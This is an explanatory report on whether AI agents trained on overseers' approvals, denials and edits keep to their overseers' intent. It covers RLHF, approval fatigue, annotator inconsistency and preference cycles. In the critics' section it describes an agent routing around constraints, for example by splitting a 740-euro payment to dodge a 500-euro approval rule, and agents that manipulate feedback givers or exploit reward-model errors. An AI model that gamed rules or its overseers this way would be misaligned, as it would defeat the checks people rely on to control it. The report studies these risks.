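# Whether AI agents that learn from human corrections stay aligned with what their overseers intend

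## What it means for an agent to learn from corrections

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and paying bills. Organisations that deploy agents often have a person who can step in to approve or refuse some actions, repair mistakes, and occasionally shut the agent down. Developers increasingly use these interventions to change how the agent behaves in future. It is an open question whether an agent that learns this way still does what its overseers intended after ten or a hundred such updates.

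In this report, an *overseer* is a person with authority to approve, deny, change or stop what an agent does. A *correction* is any act by which an overseer approves, denies, edits, overrides or stops an agent's action, or rewrites the agent's rules. Approval counts as a correction because an agent can learn from it too. A *constraint* is a limit on what the agent may do, whether someone wrote it as a rule or the agent learned it from corrections. *Intent* is what the overseers want the constraint to achieve. The constraint's wording and the overseers' corrections express this intent only in part. A *round* is one cycle in which the agent acts, overseers correct it, and the agent changes.

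### An invented purchasing agent

Suppose a small firm lets an agent buy its office supplies, but the agent must ask the office manager before paying a new supplier more than 500 euros. This job resembles those in recent research. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes a controller that checks agents' purchasing actions before they take effect. In *AGENT GYM*, Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use invoice processing to demonstrate their system for correcting agents.

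The 500-euro rule is presumably meant to prevent losses on a fraudulent or careless first order, but its wording only roughly matches that intent. Two 400-euro payments to the same new supplier comply with the rule but defeat its purpose, while a 510-euro order from an old supplier that has just changed its company name triggers an unnecessary request. A longer rule could cover both cases but would miss others.

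The main reason to have agents learn from corrections is that deployed agents go wrong and the usual way of fixing them is slow. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues list three ways this happens: agents meet cases that nobody anticipated, they misread a rule across a whole category of cases, or the rules change and the agent keeps following the old ones. Usually, an expert describes the problem to an engineer, who interprets the description, changes the code or the instructions and redeploys the agent. The expert then has to check the result, because details can get lost at each handover.

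Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, met the same difficulty earlier. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward would suit a robot helping in a household. They also collect cases where a hand-written reward led to unintended behaviour, such as agents quitting a game early to escape negative rewards. People can often recognise what they want even when they cannot write it down, and corrections make use of this ability.

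### Kinds of correction

Few overseers review every action an agent takes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common layout in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. This layout is partly meant to limit approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. In the purchasing agent's case, the office manager reviews large first payments and has six ways to respond.

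| Correction | What the overseer does | With the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Lets the proposed action go ahead | Allows a 740-euro payment to a new stationer |
| Deny | Refuses the proposed action | Refuses the payment |
| Edit | Changes the action, then lets it go ahead | Cuts the order to 450 euros |
| Override | Puts their own decision in place of the agent's | Orders the paper from the usual supplier |
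| Stop | Halts the agent, perhaps in mid-task | Cuts off its access to the bank account |
| Rewrite the rule | Changes the constraint itself | Lowers the limit to 300 euros |

Some kinds of correction are more informative than others. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, note that ratings and yes-or-no judgements are easy to collect but give little specific guidance, whereas direct edits give a clear signal but take more effort. Stopping the agent is probably the least specific correction, because it indicates that something in the preceding steps was wrong but not which step.

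### How a correction becomes learning

An agent learns from a correction only if the correction has a lasting effect. That effect can come from changing a setting in the surrounding software, a text the model reads, or the model itself.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, pauses before certain actions and shows the user what it is about to do. In one documented example, it asks to run a project's tests, and the options include "Yes", "No" and "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that form. Choosing the last option saves a rule for all future sessions in the same code repository. The software around the model enforces this rule, however the model interprets it. If the purchasing agent had a similar option, "don't ask again for this supplier", a user who chose it when approving a 740-euro payment would also let the agent pay that supplier any sum. Anthropic guards against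 this kind of surprise by offering the option only when the prompt can display everything it would allow.

Permission can also widen without anyone pressing such a button. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may mark a decision as safe to automate, and that frequent overrides may call for more constraints. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the idea into a formal test. Their agent gains autonomy in a skill only if the share of its outputs needing correction is below a set threshold and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, and a person then signs off. If the system has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass that check. The system withdraws the autonomy automatically when corrections become frequent again. Weber and Taneja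 concede that a low correction rate can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully.

**A correction can be stored as a note or rule.** Claude Code loads text files at the start of each session. Users write some of them, and Anthropic advises adding an entry when the model makes the same mistake a second time. The model writes others, based on the user's corrections and preferences. These notes guide the model, but nothing forces it to follow them, and if two of them conflict, it may follow either one.

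Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues make the stored rule much stricter. An expert explains in ordinary language what was wrong with a case, and a language model drafts a rule with explicit conditions. A program then checks that the rule catches that case and tests it on a sample of others. If the rule catches cases it should not, the language model narrows the conditions. This cycle runs up to three times before the expert decides whether to accept the rule. Accepted rules correct the agent's output after it is produced, without changing the agent itself, so they are easy to edit or withdraw.

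A developer can turn corrections into a penalty in the agent's reward, for example by scoring each completed purchase as +1 and each denial as −1, then training the agent towards a higher total. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on user reactions in this general way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how it uses the suggestions that programmers accept or reject to improve Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a similar procedure for the company's coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, observes how people respond, and combines the responses into a reward for further training.

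**Preference data.** A correction can also become a comparison between a better and a worse action in the same situation. An edit supplies both actions, since the manager evidently prefers the 450-euro order to the 740-euro one. A denial alone supplies only the worse action, so the better one has to come from elsewhere. In Weber and Taneja's design, every human correction yields such a pair, with a weight of 1. Pairs from an automatic ranking of the agent's own drafts get a weight between 0.2 and 0.5. The system first uses the pairs as a memory that it consults when a new request comes in. This can change behaviour within hours and is fully reversible. Once enough pairs have accumulated, they become training data for the model.

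### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

The best-known way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly on a learned prediction of human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People then compare the model's outputs, and those comparisons train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

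In a comparison, a person sees a prompt, *x*, and picks one of two answers to it. The chosen answer is written $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. For the purchasing agent, *x* might be "we are out of printer paper, and the cheapest offer is 740 euros from a firm we have never used". One answer might be to pay at once, and the other to ask the manager. OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, the model whose training method became the template for this kind of learning.

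The reward model, written $r_\theta$, reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. To connect scores with choices, developers usually borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimises this loss for each comparison:

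$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. If both answers score the same, the predicted probability of the human choice is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the order people chose. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding 100 to every score would not change it, and an answer that ranks above the others may still be unacceptable.

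In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. $\mathbb{E}$ means "average", *D* is the collection of training prompts, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer the model might give to prompt *x*. The second term, also averaged over the prompts, is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

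Suppose the starting model requests the manager's approval in 90% of the cases where it should and otherwise pays straight away. Training that raises the figure to 99% produces a divergence of 0.07, while training that lowers it to 10% produces a divergence of 1.76. The penalty grows with the divergence, so it discourages large changes. Developers include it because a model trained only to maximize the reward model's score ends up exploiting that model's mistakes. But the penalty measures distance from the starting model, not from anyone's intent, so if the starting model already misapplies the 500-euro rule, the penalty keeps the trained model close to that error.

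Two features of RLHF matter for agents. During the last step, no person judges the new answers. The reward model scores them in the overseers' place, so its errors about what the overseers want carry into training. Lambert also explains that standard RLHF treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode. An agent's action, however, usually changes the situation it faces next, including whether an overseer sees anything at all. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers put the leading models through many rounds of it.

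### What one denial can mean

Each of these routes needs some reading of what the correction meant. Suppose the purchasing agent asks to pay 740 euros to a new stationer, and the manager presses "Deny" and goes to lunch. Perhaps the manager distrusts this supplier. Perhaps 740 euros is too much for a first order, or this month's budget has run out. Or perhaps the agent should never make large first payments, and a person should handle them all. The four readings agree about the payment just refused and disagree about later ones:

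| Reason for the denial | Same supplier, 740 euros, next month | Another new supplier, 740 euros, today | Same supplier, 520 euros, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong supplier | Deny | Approve | Deny |
| Wrong amount | Deny | Deny | Approve |
| Wrong time | Approve | Deny | Deny |
| Never do this | Deny | Deny | Deny |

One denial cannot settle which of the four possibilities is right, though three more decisions would. There are also others, such as a manager who misread the figure. Weber and Taneja describe the general problem, writing that many models of an expert's thinking fit any finite set of observations. A sentence of explanation would help a great deal. Claude Code lets users attach one to most refusals. The model receives it as the reason for the denial and keeps working, whereas a bare "No" in the main conversation ends the agent's turn.

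### Where intent can get lost

An agent's eventual behaviour can diverge from its manager's intent in three ways. First, the manager may give corrections that don't match the intent. For example, a manager who cares about fraud may still approve a fraudulent invoice at the end of a long day. Second, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from a correction, as when the manager meant "not this month" and the agent learned "not this supplier". Third, the agent may over time stop applying a constraint as the overseers first meant it. After a year of exceptions, it might count only suppliers without a website as "new suppliers". Such a change in what a constraint permits in practice is *constraint drift* if the overseers never decided on it.

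Critics of learning from corrections have an objection at each of these points.

- **Corrections carry inconsistent or biased judgements.** Overseers disagree with one another, get tired and have prejudices, so the record of their corrections contains their errors along with their intent. An agent that learns the record faithfully will learn the errors too.
- **Corrections teach agents to route around constraints.** An agent that loses reward with every denial can do better by making sure that nobody has occasion to deny anything, for instance by splitting a 740-euro payment in two. Kaufmann and colleagues report related worries, that an agent may manipulate the person who gives the feedback or exploit errors in human judgement.
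- **Corrections wear away what the constraints mean.** Each exception shifts the working meaning of a rule a little, and enough of them may leave a limit that permits things no overseer chose to permit. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) warns that self-improvement in working systems "can become uncontrolled policy drift", and the design it describes requires human review before any lesson becomes reusable guidance.

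## How well human corrections record what overseers want

A correction can teach an agent what its overseer wants only if the overseer looked at the action and judged it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people do this when a coding agent asks for permission. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

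The share of testers who caught the dangerous command fell as the number of prompts grew, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been clicking faster from the start.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work, so they are evidently willing to refuse an agent when it gives them something they want to read.

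The experiment has two limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the result to justify making an automated reviewer the default in place of these prompts, and reported that the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. I would be surprised if developers guarding their own files did as badly as 13.6%, but there is no comparable measurement of them here.

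### How much an approval or a denial reveals

To see what these rates mean for a learner, suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests, 1% of them dangerous. Suppose also that users catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, and approve 97% of all requests, as Claude Code's users do.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 864 | 96,136 | 97,000 |
| Denied | 136 | 2,864 | 3,000 |
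| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Before anyone reviews a request, the chance that it is dangerous is 1%. Among approved requests, 864 out of 97,000 are dangerous, or about 0.9%, so the learner can infer almost nothing about danger from an approval. It can infer more from a denial, but only 136 of the 3,000 denied requests, about 4.5%, are dangerous. If users catch only 5% of dangerous requests, the rate seen late in sessions, and still deny 3% of all requests, the dangerous share of denials falls to 1.7%. The other denials need not be mistakes, since people also refuse harmless commands when they want the job done another way.

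Under the simple reward of +1 for a completed action and −1 for a denial, a dangerous request earns +0.73 on average and a safe one +0.94. The agent therefore gains from making either request, though more from the safe one.

Fatigue is only one reason people approve things they shouldn't. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the common formats. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code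 the script contains. Since these are all reports of failures, they can't show how often review works, but they do show that even a careful reader may not have the information needed to judge a request. An office manager asked to approve "pay invoice 4471" would have the same problem if the prompt left out that the supplier's bank details had changed last week.

Many developers say they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they read nothing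 when a delivery was due in three hours.

The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they probably overstated their diligence. Still, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones, which suggests that they review selectively. An approved deletion may therefore be better evidence of intent than an approved test run. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason not to rely on this difference too heavily.

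Salerno and colleagues conclude that people may repeatedly approve something because they are tired or facing a deadline, and that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a preference without other evidence. This is a problem for any design that automates a decision once people have approved it often enough.

### When approvals contradict stated rules

One remedy is to have people set limits in advance, while they are calm and no decision is waiting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, served the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

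One group approved or denied every action. A second did so only for actions a model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group, of 35 people, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Users who set rules mostly put the decision off, with 114 of their 140 rules set to "ask" and only 26 settling anything in advance. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 148 went ahead, 133 because the user approved them and 15 automatically under an "allow" rule. The group stopped about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on each action individually.

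Yan had also asked everyone beforehand about similar actions. People in the rule-writing group were asked to approve 56 overreaching actions that matched questions they had themselves answered "never", and they approved 24. A learner given only the approvals would infer that these people were happy for an assistant to do what they had earlier ruled out. It is hard to say which answer was closer to their intent, because some may have reconsidered once they saw a concrete case, and Yan's data cannot separate that from inattention.

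"Overreach" here also covers any action outside the assigned task, even one the person might want. In the group that decided everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems reasonable. Without that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. The day was also simulated, so nobody lost money or privacy by saying yes. Even so, about a third of the people in that group approved reading private messages unrelated to the task.

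### Agreement between people, and with oneself

The comparisons that train reward models come from *annotators*, people whom developers ask to rate or compare outputs. Their judgements should be more consistent than those of people interrupted by prompts while trying to finish another job, but how consistent they are depends heavily on the question.

For *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators independently chose one of four labels to record which reply they preferred. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, and all three differed on 8.3%. Random guessing would have produced 6.25% and 37.5%, respectively. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, which is well above chance but far from unanimous. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of items.

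Other tasks produce near-perfect agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was also high when Yan had three people label software tools by what they could do, such as delete, send or spend. They scored 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) helps to explain why agreement varies. Its annotators rated the same pairs of responses in several ways, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. Two managers would presumably agree more often on whether a payment exceeds 500 euros than on whether a supplier looks trustworthy.

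Annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret a question differently, not because one of them has made an error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and each can be completely consistent in applying their own meaning. A developer who treats this difference as noise or a clash of values has misread it, and would do better to ask a clearer question.

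Disagreement is harder to explain away when the same person gives different answers to the same question, but researchers seldom check for this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported whether annotators gave the same answer twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own judgments. Ten people returned after three days to compare pairs of chatbot responses that they had already judged, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but an approve-or-deny record would not capture this distinction between strong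 and weak preferences. By contrast, annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* gave highly consistent judgments when they saw a pair again with the order reversed.

The reliability of a correction may depend as much on who gives it as on the question being judged. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025) gave ten people a 20-item test of rational thinking, then asked them to mark GPT-4's answers to reasoning questions as right or wrong, in two rounds. High scorers on the test repeated their verdicts 92% of the time, and low scorers 45%. High scorers disagreed with an expert's labels on 8% of answers, and low scorers on 34%.

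The study had ten participants, and one doctoral student supplied all the expert labels, so it is closer to a pilot than a finding. The low scorers repeated their own verdicts 45% of the time, which is no better than guessing, since random answers would match about half the time. The questions also had correct answers, so the result is hard to apply to corrections that express a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues used much more data, drawn from PRISM and PluriHarms, two public collections of human ratings. They looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same annotator and counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging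 a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

The PluriHarms figure somewhat overstates the problem because some of its pairs really differed in how harmful they were. Among the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These errors did not cancel out. The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link could be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while scattered answers pull an average towards the middle. Whatever the cause, pooling everyone's ratings made the prompts look less harmful than the more consistent annotators thought they were. Ghafouri and colleagues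 leave open whether filtering the ratings would produce a better reward model.

Adding reviewers won't fix errors that mostly run in one direction. Suppose three people independently review each command, and each catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A majority vote would catch only about 5%, which is worse than one person alone. Requiring all three to approve would catch just over 35%, but it would also block many more safe commands.

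### Officials who override risk scores

Officials in courts and child-welfare agencies have been overruling software for years. The software produces a risk score or a recommendation but takes no action itself, and in the studies below nobody trained it on the overrides. These studies are useful because researchers could compare what officials did with what happened to similar cases.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concluded that people typically override algorithms in harmful ways. American judges, for example, often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk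 score. People also follow bad advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar effect in bail decisions. Lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the advice more than others. An agent trained on overrides like these could learn the disparity along with any legitimate reasons the judges had for them.

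Sentencing is a case where the two are difficult to separate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when judges began to receive risk assessments. Presenting an earlier version of the work, Doleac (2019) reported that a score just above the "low-risk" cutoff raised a defendant's chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the assessments did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

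Stevenson and Doleac read the pattern of departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. Perhaps a judge thought a young defendant deserved a second chance, whatever the predicted risk. That override would accurately record the judge's intent but would look like a mistake if measured only by reoffending. Prejudiced overrides can be just as systematic, so consistency does not show that a correction is sound.

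The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were flagged "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A technical fault, discovered later, had fed wrong inputs into some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked how workers had handled the faulty ones.

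Workers often noticed the tool's errors. They sent 66% of all cases flagged as mandatory for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. The difference was larger where the tool had understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that workers had recognised real need and were not just guessing the corrected score.

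However, most of the scoring errors were small, and workers were much less successful at spotting overstated risk outside the highest band. More than half of the wrongly flagged cases still went to investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the Allegheny tool was introduced. They contrast this with bail research by Albright, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes later research on the Allegheny tool, which found that the tool's own decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it.

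Overrides helped in Allegheny but have often done harm in court. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test the reasons, but they point to the workers' circumstances. The workers had heard the call and could consult the family's records, which still showed the information missing from the score. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether later recruits would do as well. The kind of error probably mattered too, because a person can look up a missing record, whereas a judge who doubts a prediction about reoffending has nothing comparable to check it against.

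### Better conditions for judgement

Allegheny's workers had information, training and time, while a developer clicking through command prompts often has none of these. The permission studies therefore don't show that people cannot judge what agents do. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people can judge agents when they have more information, though it doesn't measure accuracy because nobody has established how many of those plans deserved rejection. A plan gives people a purpose and a sequence of steps to assess before the work begins.

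Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of context directly, focusing on actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

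Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in a sentence, with links to the evidence.

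| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first display and the last, while the time per decision doubled. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising that information brought a further gain, but one small enough to be due to chance.

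With the last display's error rates, the chance that an approved request is dangerous in the earlier example of 100,000 requests would fall from 1% to about 0.3%, compared with about 0.9% with ordinary prompts. Denials would improve much less. About 5% of denied requests would be dangerous, because reviewers also refuse 14% of safe requests, which are far more common. Both figures are probably optimistic, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and each participant made 12 decisions rather than hundreds.

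Even in these conditions, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 out of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays. More time would not necessarily help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, although they had as long as they wanted. An office manager may well stop a fraudulent payment if the screen shows that the supplier's bank details have changed. But if the forged invoice matches every record on the screen, the manager will probably approve it, and the agent will learn from that approval too.

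## What a learner can infer from flawed or ambiguous corrections

Mistakenly approving one forged record among thousands of sound ones does little harm, as long as reviewers' mistakes are random. If reviewers tend to err in the same direction, more data can make the agent worse.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose reviewers judge whether payments are safe, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A learner that follows the majority of 11 reviewers will be right about 92% of the time. But if each reviewer is right only 40% of the time on a deceptive class of payments, such as invoices from a known supplier with new bank details, the learner will be right about 25% of the time on those payments.

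| Each reviewer is right | One reviewer | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% |

The same thing happens inside the reward model in RLHF, even though RLHF does not count votes. With unlimited comparisons, training settles on a score gap equal to the logarithm of the odds that people choose the better action. If they choose it 70% of the time, the better action scores 0.85 higher. If they choose it 40% of the time, it scores 0.41 lower, and more data makes the reward model more likely to learn this wrong order.

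An overall accuracy figure can hide frequent errors on one type of invoice. If invoices with new bank details make up 5% of the total, and reviewers judge 40% of those and 90% of the rest correctly, their overall accuracy is 87.5%.

Experiments with artificial noise show that reward models tolerate a surprising amount of random error. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Learning still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely, and they suspect that the noise needs more samples to average out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomized a growing share of the labels. On RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%, the reward model scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters, and 53.2% with all of them random. The noise reduced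 accuracy more on hard questions. With three quarters of the labels random, accuracy on the difficult chat items was already down to 54.8%.

Real mistakes follow patterns that make them harder for a learner to handle. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so errors cluster where the learner most needs help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can push their judgements in one direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that raters who share working conditions may all shift together. On this argument, a reward model will learn the shift, and a larger dataset won't reliably remove it. The harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined could be an example, since less consistent annotators gave lower ratings.

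### When majority preferences form a cycle

Voting can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the firm needs printer paper, and three overseers rank the purchasing agent's options differently:

| Overseer | Main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget holder | Price | Pay the cheap new stationer now | Ask for approval first | Order from the usual supplier |
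| Office manager | Fraud | Ask for approval first | Order from the usual supplier | Pay the cheap new stationer now |
| Warehouse head | Delay | Order from the usual supplier | Pay the cheap new stationer now | Ask for approval first |

Each overseer's ranking makes sense, but two of the three prefer paying now to asking, two prefer asking to using the usual supplier, and two prefer the usual supplier to paying now. A reward function can't match all three majorities, because it gives each option a single number, and paying can't score higher than asking if asking scores higher than the usual supplier and the usual supplier scores higher than paying.

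Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, leaving ties aside, a reward function can match the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With three options, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle. As the number of options grows, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty if people's rankings are independent and no option is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest.

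Overseers with the same employer and training do not rank options independently at random, so cycles are probably rarer among them than this result implies. A choice between approving and denying cannot produce a cycle, which requires at least three options. The risk grows when developers pool edits and comparisons from many people with different jobs.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on a cycle of preferences still returns scores, but the scores depend on which comparisons the developer happened to collect. If the purchasing agent's data contain all three comparisons equally often, all three options get the same score. If nobody compared the usual supplier with the new stationer, the data contain only a two-to-one preference for paying the new stationer over asking, and a two-to-one preference for asking over using the usual supplier.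 The reward model multiplies these odds and predicts that 80% of people would rather pay the new stationer than use the usual supplier, when only one of the three would.

One alternative is to train the agent on the pairwise preferences without reducing them to scores. The agent would then respond to this cycle by choosing each option a third of the time. Liu and colleagues value such mixing because it preserves minority opinions in a chatbot's answers. Mixing works badly for a spending limit, since the agent would pay an unvetted supplier one time in three. The overseers would do better to look for a fourth option that a majority prefers to each of the other three, such as letting the agent pay small deposits to new suppliers.

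### Preferences that look like mistakes

A learner with a single overseer has to decide which of that person's choices were mistakes without taking a vote among several overseers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the learner cannot determine this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which says what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. Together they produce the person's behaviour, or policy:

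$$p(R) = \pi$$

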